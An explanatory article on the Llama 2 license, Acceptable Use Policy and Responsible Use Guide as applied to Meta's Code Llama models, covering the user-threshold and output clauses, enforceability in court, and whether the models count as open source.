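# Code Llama's License, Acceptable Use Policy and Responsible Use Guide, and How They Were Received

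## What did Code Llama's license allow and forbid?

Code Llama is a family of large language models that write, complete and explain computer code. Meta released it on 24 August 2023. Meta made it by training Llama 2, the general-purpose language model it had released a month earlier, further on code and text about code. A programmer can give Code Llama a request in English or an unfinished file, and it will produce code in Python, C++, Java and other common languages.

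The first models came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Meta added a 70-billion-parameter (70B) model on 29 January 2024, in an update to its original announcement, *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding* (2023). Each size has three variants, making twelve models in all. The base model continues whatever code or text it receives. Code Llama - Python had extra training on Python. Code Llama - Instruct was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset, to follow requests and refuse some of them. In Meta's own tests, the 34B version scored 53.7% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, which was about the same as ChatGPT at the time.

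Meta published the weights of all twelve Code Llama models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on without the maker's involvement. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps ChatGPT on its own servers and can close a customer's account. Once the weights were out, Meta had to rely mostly on documents to influence how people used the models: the Llama 2 Community License, an Acceptable Use Policy listing prohibited uses, and a Responsible Use Guide with non-binding advice for developers.

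### How Llama 2's terms came to cover Code Llama

Meta announced that it would release Code Llama under Llama 2's license, and repeated this in a newsroom post, *Introducing Code Llama, an AI Tool for Coding*. It never wrote a separate license for Code Llama. In a copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the 85-byte LICENSE file only refers readers to the license in Llama 2's repository and gives the address. A second file, of 105 bytes, refers them to Llama 2's use policy in the same way, and neither of these Llama 2 documents mentions Code Llama by name.

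The license terms apply to Code Llama because of how they define "Llama 2". The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) defines it as the language models, weights, code and other elements that Meta distributes at one particular download page on its website. The model card (the fact sheet that accompanies a model) on the official page for the largest Instruct model, Meta's *CodeLlama-70b-Instruct-hf*, directs readers to that same page for the license. So whatever Meta offers there counts as Llama 2 under the contract, whatever its name. One odd result of this drafting is that anyone who redistributes Code Llama has to include a notice stating that "Llama 2" is under license from Meta.

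Users could accept the license in more than one way. In the repository's original instructions, Meta told them to accept it on its website and wait for approval, then download the files through an emailed link. Meta's official Hugging Face page displays the full license and use policy, and visitors have to log in and share contact details with Meta before they can access the files.

Access to the first Hugging Face copies was looser. Hugging Face's own staff uploaded them, and the file history of Hugging Face's *CodeLlama-13b-hf* (2023) dates the license file to release day. The page for the smallest base model, Hugging Face's *Code Llama*, is labeled non-official and refers readers to Meta's repository, but it has no form or button for accepting the terms, so someone could download the model without seeing them. Under the license's opening paragraphs, a person agrees either by clicking "I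 Accept" or "by using or distributing any portion or element of the Llama Materials" (the models plus their documentation). It is less certain that a court would hold a user to terms accepted in the second way. The next section discusses this along with other doubts about enforcement.

### The ordinary clauses

Section 1(a) lets licensees use, copy, distribute and modify the models and build new works from them, anywhere in the world, without paying royalties. Commercial use is allowed. The grant covers only rights that Meta holds, and a licensee cannot transfer it to someone else.

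Anyone who distributes the model or something derived from it must include a copy of the agreement, which is meant to ensure that the terms reach each new user. Use must also comply with the law and with the Acceptable Use Policy, which Section 1(b)(iv) makes part of the contract. Among many other things, the policy prohibits creating malware.

Section 5(b) lets licensees own the modifications they make. A company that fine-tunes Code Llama on its internal codebase owns its changes, while Meta keeps ownership of the underlying model. The license has no equivalent provision on who owns the code the model generates, and Meta warned in the original repository that this code might be subject to third-party licenses, including open-source ones. A model trained on other people's programs can reproduce part of one, and the original author's license terms may then apply to the copied code.

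The license places much of the legal risk of using Code Llama on the user. Section 3 provides the models and their output "as is" and disclaims any warranty of non-infringement. Section 4 excludes Meta's liability for lost profits and for indirect or consequential damages. Section 5(c) requires licensees to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model, with no cap on the amount.

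Section 5(c) also ends a user's license if the user brings an intellectual-property claim over the model or its outputs against any entity, not just Meta. The clause is usually summarized as "sue Meta and you lose your license", but a dispute with Meta over advertising bills would not trigger it. Suppose a software company uses Code Llama internally, then discovers that a competitor has shipped Code Llama output that copies the company's own library. If the company sues the competitor for copyright infringement over that output, its license ends on the day it files.

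The agreement remains in force until terminated. Meta may terminate it if a licensee breaches any term, and the licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. California law governs the agreement, and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes arising from it.

### The 700-million-user clause

People often misread Section 2, the best-known part of the license. It requires a company to get a separate license from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before "the Llama 2 version release date". That date is 18 July 2023, so only June 2023 counts.

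The count covers every product or service of the licensee and its affiliates, whether or not it uses a language model. A company over the limit has no rights under the license until Meta grants them "in its sole discretion", so it could not let its own engineers try Code Llama on an internal project. Four invented companies illustrate these rules.

| Company | Users in June 2023 | What happened next | Must it ask Meta? |
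|---|---|---|---|
| A, a social network | 750 million | Any later change in size | Yes, even if it has since shrunk |
| B, a messaging service | 650 million | Grew to 900 million | No |
| C, a startup | None | Founded in 2024, grew fast | No, at any size |
| D, a retailer with 750 million users | 750 million | Bought a finished coding product with Code Llama inside | No, for that product |

Section 2 does not apply to Company D because Section 1(b)(ii) exempts anyone who receives the model from a licensee as part of "an integrated end user product". If D downloaded the weights itself, it would be in the same position as A. The table leaves out a harder case, in which A buys C in 2025. C might then count as having an affiliate with 750 million users in June 2023, or the clause might cover only companies that were affiliates on the release date. Meta did not define "affiliate", and the wording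 allows either reading. Meta also did not explain whether a person who uses two of a company's products counts once or twice.

The clause counts a company's users as of a single date, and nothing elsewhere in the license requires a company to count again. Many readers nevertheless took the clause for a continuing cap. Targett's *Meta's Llama 2 AI is free and not just for research* says that users must request a special license if their product's monthly users exceed 700 million, and WIRED and some guides to model licenses read it the same way. On that reading, company B would have to request a license from Meta as soon as it grew past the threshold.

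Meta kept the same date for Code Llama, both in August 2023 and when it released the 70B model in January 2024. The copy of the license on the 70B page omits the line giving the date but still refers to the "Llama 2 version release date" in Section 2, so someone reading only that page could not tell which month to check.

### Who was meant to pay

On the day Llama 2 came out, Fortune (2023) took the clause as a sign that Meta had its competitors in mind. The researcher Nathan Lambert told the magazine that few machine-learning products were near the threshold, since ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. He was right, but the clause reaches a little further than that suggests, because users of a company's search engine or phone software also count toward the total.

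Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the purpose eight days later, when an analyst asked whether Llama might take Meta into selling to businesses. According to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), he said Meta had no public cloud and did not plan to build one, so it had included a term under which the largest companies, "specifically ones that are going to have public cloud offerings", would need a business arrangement. He named Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If they were going to resell the model as a service, Meta thought it should get "some portion of the revenue". He did not expect much money soon, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, added that Llama would not produce a separate revenue line.

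He was just as open about what Meta wanted from everyone else. Outside developers would find security problems and make the models cheaper to run, which could save Meta a good deal on its own infrastructure, and engineers who already used Meta's tools would be easier to hire. For all of that Meta needed wide adoption, so it makes sense that the license is free for nearly everybody. (Zuckerberg called it an "open source license" on the same call, a label that the Open Source Initiative, in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, rejected.)

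The clause fits this purpose only loosely. Zuckerberg described a charge on cloud resellers, but the clause applies based on audience size. It covers a large social network with no cloud business, while a specialist hosting company with a few thousand corporate customers can resell Code Llama without asking Meta for permission.

Some hosts did pay Meta. A newly unredacted filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by book authors over Llama's training data, revealed in March 2025 that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that companies hosting Llama models earn from users. TechCrunch's *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) noted that Zuckerberg had written in a July 2024 blog post that selling access to Llama was not Meta's business model. The filing does not name the hosts. Meta's published list of partners includes Amazon, Microsoft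 and Google, along with smaller firms such as Groq and Databricks, which Section 2 almost certainly didn't cover. The filing confirms that Zuckerberg's deals, or similar ones, went ahead, but it is unclear how many the clause forced, how much the hosts paid, and whether Code Llama earned Meta anything. The judge's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives Meta's estimate of its 2025 generative-AI revenue as $2 billion to $3 billion, but that figure covers all its generative-AI products.

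Later developers have written size thresholds that come closer to what Zuckerberg described. Under the *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a company that uses the model in a product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2" in that product, but doesn't need permission. For *Kimi-K3*, whose weights came out in July 2026, Moonshot kept a similar display rule and added another requirement. A business that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue passes $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that seven providers were already offering the model on the day of release. Unlike Meta's clause, the K3 license specifically targets resellers, exempts internal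 use and measures size over a rolling period, so a company that starts below the threshold can become subject to it later. It also applies to much smaller companies. According to an analysis in the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds the limit, and Moonshot will probably take a share of revenue from the resulting deals.

### The output clause, when the output is code

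Section 1(b)(v) forbids licensees to use the model, "or any output or results" of it, to improve "any other large language model (excluding Llama 2 or derivative works thereof)". This restriction got less attention than the user threshold, but it affects far more people. Since Code Llama counts as Llama 2, a developer may generate practice problems with it and fine-tune Code Llama on them, but using them to train a competitor's large language model would breach the license.

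This rule is fairly easy to obey with a chatbot, because people know when they are collecting its answers as training data. It is harder to obey with code, because a programmer may accept a suggestion from Code Llama, edit it, and commit it to a public repository, where nothing marks which lines came from the model. Another company may then include those lines when it gathers public repositories to train its own language model.

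The programmer, who used the output to write software, probably hasn't broken the license. Whether the other company has depends on whether it is a licensee. If it has never used a Llama 2 model, it hasn't accepted the license. The duty to pass on the agreement applies to the model and works derived from it, and the license lists outputs separately from both, so publishing the code doesn't bind whoever finds it to the license. If the company does use Code Llama somewhere in its business, a literal reading of the clause would put it in breach for training on public code whose origin it can't check. The clause covers "any" output, with no exception for output that other people generated.

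The ban also covers using the model itself to improve another language model, which creates a second problem, specific to coding assistants. Read literally, it forbids an engineer from letting Code Llama complete even a few lines of a training script for an unrelated language model. Meta probably did not intend this. The clause seems aimed at rivals copying a chatbot's answers in bulk, and Meta applied it to Code Llama unchanged, along with the rest of the text.

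Meta later dropped the ban for newer models. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* of July 2024 lets licensees use outputs to create, train or improve other AI models, provided that the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama". Unmarked code remains a problem, though a milder one, because developers who cannot identify Llama's output in their training data can hardly know to rename their model. Code Llama stayed under the Llama 2 license, so the ban still applied to it.

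### Present status

Code Llama is now a legacy product, but people can still download it. In *Code Llama*, a Real Python entry updated in November 2026, Pozo Ramos reports that Meta archived the repository in 2025 and no longer maintains the models. Meta's coding work has moved to newer families, including the coding-focused Muse models. Code Llama's 85-byte license file refers readers to the Llama 2 repository, whose introduction, Meta's *Llama 2*, now has "Deprecated" in its heading. Meta's website still linked to the Code Llama weights in March 2026, and the company's Hugging Face page for the 70B Instruct model was online that July, with 729 downloads over the preceding month.

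Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (December 2025) described Zuckerberg turning Meta toward a model that customers would pay to use. None of this changes Code Llama's terms. The license has no expiry date, and a company that downloads the weights today accepts the same output clause and indemnity as one that did so in August 2023. It must also answer the same question about how many users it had in June 2023.

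## What did the Acceptable Use Policy and Responsible Use Guide ask, and could Meta enforce them?

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* lists roughly 25 things that licensees promise not to do with the model, sorted into four groups. The first three cover breaking the law or violating other people's rights, helping with activities that risk death or bodily harm, and intentionally deceiving people. The fourth has a single item, which requires licensees to tell end users about any known dangers of their AI system. Licensees also agree not to "allow others to use" the model in the prohibited ways, so a company that sells a product built on Code Llama takes on some responsibility for what its customers do.

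The license incorporates the policy by giving its web address, and the policy gives the same address for its most recent copy. Neither document specifies whether a later revision would bind someone who accepted the license in 2023.

### The items that matter for code

Meta wrote the policy for a general-purpose model, and much of it (eating disorders, fake reviews, unlicensed medical advice) has little to do with programming. The most relevant item for Code Llama, 1(h), forbids licensees to create or help create malicious code, malware or viruses, or to do "anything else that could disable, overburden, interfere with or impair" a website or computer system. Read literally, the quoted wording is so broad that it covers engineers who flood their own website with traffic to find out when it fails.

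Item 1(h) has no exception for security research or for tests that the system's owner has agreed to. Meta did allow for consent elsewhere in the policy. Item 3(d) bans impersonating someone "without consent, authorization, or legal right", and item 1(f) restricts handling private information only where the licensee lacks the legally required consents. A strict reader could conclude that Meta deliberately left consent out of 1(h). But 1(h) comes under the heading about violating the law or others' rights, and a company that tests its own website does neither. On that reading, 1(h) covers only code that breaks the law or violates someone's rights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, which covers the whole Llama family and explains several other terms in the policy, doesn't settle the question.

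Meta was not the only developer without a comprehensive exemption for researchers. Longpre and colleagues found that none of seven major developers offered one, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's April 2024 analysis for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such an exemption, because they feared that people who probe models for safety problems could be punished for it.

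Item 2(a) prohibits uses related to the military, warfare, nuclear industries, espionage, and anything subject to ITAR, the US export rules for military technology. It is unclear how far "related to" reaches. Payroll software for an army is related to the military, for example, but it doesn't risk death or injury, and the group's heading refers to activities that do. The ban is also negotiable, since Meta's FAQ invites government agencies and their partners, among others, to write in about uses that the policy currently prohibits. Klyman points out a drawback of such private arrangements, which is that the company and its clients know where the model is in use, while regulators and the public may still believe that the published policy determines this.

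Item 2(d) covers the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". The FAQ defines critical infrastructure as whatever governments consider essential to society and the economy, such as highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities. In its example, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid, even if it holds an official certificate as an infrastructure operator, but may use it for work unrelated to running the grid. It is less clear whether an engineer may use Code Llama to write control software for a substation. The software helps operate the grid but the model does not, and the FAQ doesn't say whether Meta would count that as operation.

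Item 3(e) bans "representing that the use of Llama 2 or outputs are human-generated". This covers false claims but doesn't require programmers to label generated code. A contractor who promises a client handwritten code and delivers code generated by Code Llama would breach it. A programmer who commits generated code under her own name probably wouldn't, because the item is in the group on intentional deception and her colleagues may well know that she uses an assistant.

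### Example: a penetration-testing assistant

Suppose a small security firm wants to fine-tune Code Llama to help with penetration testing, in which a client hires specialists to break into its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The firm plans to train the model on published exploits (programs that take advantage of a particular flaw) and have it write new ones. Its testers work only with the client's written permission.

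The policy allows much of what the assistant would do, such as explaining a vulnerability, reviewing the client's code, suggesting a patch or drafting the final report. But writing an exploit may break item 1(h). If "malicious" describes what a program can do, the exploit is malicious code, and 1(h) forbids both the exploit and the fine-tuning that made it possible. If it describes the program's purpose, an exploit written at the client's request is not malicious, but the item also covers anything that "could" impair a computer system. An exploit that takes over a server could do that whatever the tester intends. The firm would then have to rely on the group's heading and argue that a test with permission violates nobody's rights.

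A firm that sold the assistant to other security firms would be in a worse position, because it has promised not to allow others to use the model for prohibited purposes. It can't easily check that all its buyers have permission from the owners of the systems they attack.

The policy gives addresses for reporting violations but none for asking permission. According to the FAQ, anyone with a prohibited or unclear use can send a detailed request to llamamodels@meta.com, and Meta will consider it case by case. Meta publishes no criteria or deadline for these decisions. A firm that asks would be wise to get a specific answer in writing, since the FAQ is not part of the license and doesn't always match the license's terms. For example, the FAQ describes the Llama 2 output clause as a ban on training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the clause itself covers only large language models.

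### What the guide recommended

Meta published the first edition of its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) with Llama 2 in July 2023. Its table of contents ends at page 22 and lists no section on code. In August, Meta reissued the guide for Code Llama. It kept the general structure (page 5 of the August edition still has "July 2023" in the footer) and added pages 23 to 25, titled "Addendum: Introducing Code Llama".

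The addendum advises developers to begin with a content policy that states what their product may and may not generate. It says that code models should avoid producing malware, and that developers should consider how an attacker might phrase a request for it. Developers should then evaluate the model on code benchmarks, and preferably also on general ones, such as TruthfulQA for truthfulness and ToxiGen for toxic language.

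The advice on training data is more demanding. Developers should consider restricting malicious code in the data they use for fine-tuning. If the product's output will go into production systems, they should also ensure that the training code is "free of relevant security vulnerabilities", because a model imitates its training code, including the flaws. A small company probably could not fully meet this standard. Code Llama had already been trained on a large body of publicly available code, which surely contained mistakes, and screening the fine-tuning data does not correct them.

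Meta also recommends two separate safety studies, one of malware that a user asks for and one of vulnerable code that the model produces by accident. For the malware study, it suggests red teaming with the help of specialists, which means trying to make the model produce harmful output. They should look at clearly malicious prompts and judge whether the answers go beyond what anyone can already find online. By this measure, a model that repeats a well-known textbook exploit would matter less than one that helps a beginner write something new.

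In the addendum, Meta also recommends the Instruct models for code generation because it fine-tuned them to give "helpful and safe" answers. Meta repeated the recommendation on a product page, *Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding*.

The guide's advice is voluntary. The license, as Meta reproduces it on the 70B model's page, makes the Acceptable Use Policy binding but doesn't mention the guide. The guide comes with each download, so it may count as part of the "Documentation" that the license lets people copy and modify, but no clause requires anyone to follow it. The addendum is also worded as advice. Nearly all of its recommendations use "should", and its only "must" is a reminder to obey the Acceptable Use Policy. The penetration-testing firm could therefore ignore the advice about malicious code in training data without breaching anything, but it would still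 have to comply with item 1(h).

In the model card, Meta puts use in languages other than English out of scope, though in the addendum it suggests, as a possible project, teaching the Instruct model to understand non-English instructions. The conflict probably has little legal effect because, as Klyman notes, model cards are not enforceable contracts.

### The addendum in later editions

The April 2024 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) kept the addendum, updated for the 70B model. Meta now recommended testing code models with CyberSecEval, its own benchmark for whether a model writes insecure code or complies with a cyberattacker's requests. It also added a section on safeguards around the model, including Code Shield, a tool that detects insecure code as a model generates it. Code Shield did not replace any of the earlier advice. It targets unintended security flaws, so it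 would do little to stop a user who wants working malware.

Meta removed the addendum three months later, when it rewrote the guide for Llama 3.1. Meta's July *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) replaced it with two pages on coding with any language model. These pages keep most of the advice about data, benchmarks and expert testing, but drop the recommendation to use Code Llama - Instruct. They also name a second tool, Llama Guard, for limiting helpful answers to requests for cyberattacks. A new sentence states that developers are "ultimately responsible" for finding safeguards that suit their product. Meta's September *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) has the same coding advice, so developers who downloaded Code Llama that autumn would have found no section about it in the newest guide.

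### What Meta can do about a breach

The FAQ confirms that Meta has no access to a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user sends them to Meta or publishes them. Meta also cannot turn off a copy on someone else's computer. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that nobody had found a reliable way to prevent harmful modification of openly released weights. The Instruct models' refusals are a weak substitute for enforcement because a user can fine-tune them away or start from the base model.

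Meta thus depends on other people to report violations. The policy gives an email address for this, LlamaUseReport@meta.com, and separate channels for reporting bugs and risky output. The Code Llama addendum repeats the other channels but omits this address, which appears earlier in the guide. Reporting works reasonably well when a company openly advertises a prohibited product, but badly for malware, because a victim who finds a malicious program on a server usually can't tell whether a model helped write it, let alone which one.

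If Meta learns of a breach and terminates the license, it cannot check that the user has deleted the model, and its remaining option is to sue.

Enforcement is somewhat more feasible when people use Code Llama through a hosting company, which can see accounts and close them. Klyman compares enforcement on hosted services to content moderation on social media, and calls strict enforcement "near impossible" for models that people run locally. But developers' public policies often don't specify whether a cloud company has to enforce them, and cloud companies have their own acceptable use policies with different rules.

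Outsiders know little about how often any of this happens. Klyman cites a 2023 Stanford index of ten leading developers. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Social media companies disclose more. Meta publishes figures on the content it removes from Instagram, and it could also publish the number of reports it receives about Llama.

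Klyman argues that a policy can discourage misuse even without much enforcement, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule. That seems right, but for a code model it means that item 1(h) may deter more security research than crime. Lawyers at a bank or a respectable penetration-testing firm will read the policy before the engineers download anything, but someone who writes ransomware won't read it.

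### Would the terms hold up in court?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) makes the most detailed case for doubting that such terms can be enforced. Peter Henderson teaches computer science and public policy at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. They begin with copyright, which gives a license force because the owner can sue people who copy the work without permission. But a court might treat model weights as purely functional, like a procedure, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. Developers probably have no copyright in the outputs either. If copyright covers neither, a user may not need Meta's permission.

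Meta could reply that its license is also a contract. A person who clicks "I Accept" promises to follow the policy in return for the files, and people can make binding promises about things that nobody owns. Henderson and Lemley accept that this argument might work, but they see two obstacles.

One obstacle to enforcement is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Copyright law is federal and contract law is state law, and courts in some parts of the country refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright leaves free. Preemption threatens the output clause more than a ban on writing malware, because the clause restricts what people do with text and code that Meta probably doesn't own, while the ban restricts conduct that has little to do with copying. The output clause also protects Meta from competitors, so antitrust law and public policy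 could count against it too. Henderson and Lemley likewise expect terms against competition to fare worse than terms on responsible use, so the policy is probably easier to enforce than the output clause.

The other obstacle is that a contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose Ana accepts the license on Meta's website and passes the weights to Ben without the agreement, and Ben uses them to write a virus. If Meta holds a copyright in the weights, it can sue Ben for copying them without permission. If it doesn't, it can only pursue Ana for failing to pass on the agreement, because Ben never agreed to anything. Prosecutors could still charge Ben over the virus.

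People who downloaded one of the early Hugging Face copies without clicking "I Accept" fall between Ana and Ben. American courts usually enforce terms that a person clicked to accept, but are much more reluctant to do so when the person had no clear notice of them. A company whose engineers knew about the license would have trouble claiming ignorance of it, while someone who found the files on a third-party site might have a good defense.

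Meta might gain little even if it clearly won. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the party that received the promise, but Meta gave the model away for free, and the harm from a virus falls on its victims. Meta would more likely ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the breach. Terminating the license could weaken Meta's position if it has no copyright to rely on. The promise to follow the policy is not among the sections that the license says survive termination, so a user who kept the weights might be breaching little more than the duty to delete them.

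No court had been asked these questions when Henderson and Lemley wrote. Developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for money or an injunction over their terms of use. Cost doesn't seem to explain this, since some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. They also had suitable cases. The license for the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibits using it to harass people, and many people have used such models to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney eventually used public law to sue websites that made such images, but the models' developers did not sue.

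Meta has nonetheless presented its policy to the US government as a safeguard. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked in 2024 whether open models could harm equity in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta mentioned its responsible use guides and the high-risk uses that the Llama 2 policy prohibits. California's AI Transparency Act goes further by making private licenses part of the law. It requires developers to make licensees keep a system for labeling AI-generated content, and to revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled it. Henderson and Lemley think this approach relies too much on terms that no court has tested. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit those directly, which would also mean researchers didn't need a company's permission.

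## Is Code Llama open source?

Code Llama is not open source by the definition most of the software industry uses, which is maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative. The Llama 2 license fails at least two of the ten criteria in that definition, but Meta's researchers and much of the press used the "open source" label anyway. The label also has legal consequences in the European Union, where developers of open-source models have fewer duties.

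### What people called it at release

In its announcement, Meta recommended "an open approach" and said that Code Llama had outperformed open-source code models, but it never directly called Code Llama open source. *Code Llama*, the research paper by Rozière, Gehring, Gloeckle and colleagues (2023), went further. It called the license "permissive", a word programmers normally use for open-source licenses with few conditions, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, and ranked the largest Code Llama model first "among open-source models" on several benchmarks.

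Most reporters simply called Code Llama "open source". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Launches AI Coding Software to Compete With OpenAI* (2023), SiliconANGLE's *Meta's new Code Llama large language model optimized for programming tasks* (2023) and VentureBeat all did so on release day. But WIRED told its readers that Code Llama's license was not a regular open-source license.

### The Open Source Initiative's objection

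The Open Source Initiative had objected a month before Code Llama's release, when Meta called Llama 2 open source. Its argument also applies to Code Llama because the license is the same.

The Open Source Initiative considers software open source only if its license meets every criterion in the organization's definition, so publishing the files is not enough. Code Llama's license fails two of the criteria. The 700-million-user clause withholds the ordinary license from the largest companies, which violates criterion 5's ban on discrimination against persons or groups. The Acceptable Use Policy rules out whole areas of work, such as operating critical infrastructure, which violates criterion 6's ban on discrimination against fields of endeavor.

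Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director at the time, gave a reason why criterion 5 could matter to more companies than Google and Amazon. He told Chan and Hays (2023), in the Business Insider article *Meta's new 'open source' Llama 2 AI model isn't so open after all*, that someone who used the model to solve a problem for hundreds of millions of people might have to ask Meta for permission, and would have nobody to ask if Meta no longer existed. The worry about permission is mostly misplaced, since Meta's spokesperson told the same reporters that companies which grow past the threshold can "continue to use Llama 2 freely". The worry about Meta no longer existing is real, but only for companies already over the limit in June 2023.

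The Initiative's reason for criterion 6 is that nobody can predict what software will be good for. Its example is Linux, whose core now runs in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. If Linux's license had contained Meta's ban on operating "transportation technologies", some of those uses would have needed a special arrangement. The Initiative even objects to a rule that users must obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust. For a code model, such a conflict could arise if a programmer legally writes encryption software in one country and sells it to customers in another that restricts it.

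The Initiative's post doesn't discuss the output clause, which also seems to fail criterion 6, since building other language models is a field of endeavor.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes its own language models, made a similar complaint in July 2023. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023) reproduces EleutherAI's post, which praised Llama 2 for having Meta's "most permissive license yet" but accused Meta of spreading misinformation by calling the model open source. EleutherAI supported Meta releasing weights, so its objection did not come from opposition to the release.

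The Initiative repeated its position in 2025 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which found the same two failures in the Llama 3 licenses and added that newer versions excluded "any persons in the European Union". The exclusion is narrower, at least for Llama 4, according to license text that a participant quoted in the Initiative's discussion forum. Meta withholds rights only in multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), and only from people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Code Llama handles only text, and its license is worldwide.

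### Meta's replies

Meta's spokesperson described the Llama 2 license to Chan and Hays as "a bespoke commercial license that balances open access to the models with responsibility". The spokesperson came close to conceding the Initiative's point, since writing your own commercial terms is different from adopting an open-source license.

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research group, offered a fuller defense that October in The Verge's *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023). She argued that AI models carry more risks than ordinary software and that licenses should change to fit them. Her main example was liability, since a model trained on vast amounts of other people's work may produce something that infringes copyright, and existing software licenses don't deal with that. Maffulli partly agreed, and told The Verge that licenses needed rethinking to address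 the limits of copyright in AI models.

Pineau's example fits Code Llama well, since the model can reproduce somebody else's program. It supports terms about liability, such as the warranty disclaimer and the indemnity, but does little to justify the user threshold or the ban on training rival models. Her other explanation in the same interview, that Meta has to weigh the benefits of sharing against the possible cost to its business, is more convincing for those two terms.

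A year later, the Initiative published a separate definition for AI, and Meta rejected it. "There is no single open source AI definition," Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen said in The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024), adding that earlier definitions do not capture the complexity of today's models. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) noted that the Initiative can't stop anyone from calling a product open source.

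The Initiative replied in 2025 that the new definition isn't needed to judge Meta's licenses because they already fail the old one. That seems right, because Section 2 would disqualify any software license that contained it, regardless of the hard questions AI raises about training data and weights.

Meta has since varied the terms it uses for its models. It called Llama 4 "open weight" rather than open source, according to an April 2025 Euronews article excerpted on the Open Source Initiative's *Euro News* page. *Scoop* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Meta planned to eventually offer versions of its next models under an open-source license, after deciding which parts to keep proprietary.

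### The case for a middle category

Meta also objects to treating openness as a yes-or-no question. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* reports Meta's view that developers should be able to choose from a spectrum of openness because large models are so expensive and complex. Meta added that few models met the Initiative's draft AI definition and that none of those was state-of-the-art.

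A startup could build a product on Code Llama and sell it without paying Meta for the model, and could keep doing so after Meta stopped supporting the model. If the product was an autocomplete tool, the practical difference between Meta's license and Apache 2.0 would have been small. Meta's license added an indemnity, some extra notices and a list of prohibited uses that the startup probably never planned to engage in. The difference is much larger for a security firm that writes exploits or a laboratory that wants to train a new language model on Code Llama's outputs.

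The term "open-weights model" already describes a middle category, though, so there is no need to stretch "open source" to cover one. Ali Farhadi took roughly this position. He directs the Allen Institute for AI, which developed a more transparent model called OLMo. He said of the Llama models that "we love them, we celebrate them", but that "they are just not open source".

### What Meta published and what it kept back

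A license governs what people may do with the files they receive, but it doesn't determine which files a developer releases. A developer could release weights under an open-source license while keeping the training data and training code secret.

The European Open Source AI Index's *CodeLlama* entry examines the release item by item, using the 70B Instruct model. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0, released on 28 October 2024, covers many of the same topics. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and that they have the materials they need to modify it.

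| Item | What the European Open Source AI Index found | What the Open Source AI Definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Available after a request and a consent form | Weights under terms that the Initiative approves |
| Training data | Undisclosed for the base model, proprietary for the Instruct model | Enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Training code | None in the repository | All the code for processing data, training and running the model |
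| Documentation | A preprint and a basic model card, but no datasheet or peer-reviewed paper | A full description of the data and how the developer processed it |
| License | Llama 2 Community License, without the Initiative's approval | Permission for any use, without having to ask |

The index's assessment of the data is slightly harsh. It uses "base model" to mean Llama 2 70B and cites the Llama 2 paper, but Rozière and colleagues disclose a little more about the code that Meta added. In the main training stage, 85% of the samples came from 859 gigabytes of publicly available code, 8% from text about code and 7% from general text. They also explain how they made about 14,000 exercises for the Instruct models. Llama 2 wrote interview-style questions, the 7B Code Llama wrote tests and ten possible solutions for each, and the researchers kept the first solution that passed. Their description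 is detailed enough for someone to repeat this procedure, but nobody could reassemble the 859 gigabytes of code because they don't name the repositories it came from.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, brought up the missing training data in WIRED's article on the release. Without that data, a programmer who suspects that a suggestion copies someone's library can't search the training set for the original. Researchers also can't check whether the model was trained on the answers to a benchmark such as HumanEval.

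The index appears to contradict Meta about the training code. Meta's announcement says "training recipes" are available in the repository, but the index lists no training code there. Rozière and colleagues promise only inference code, which runs a finished model. Their paper gives learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, which would help an engineer write new training code but wouldn't satisfy the definition.

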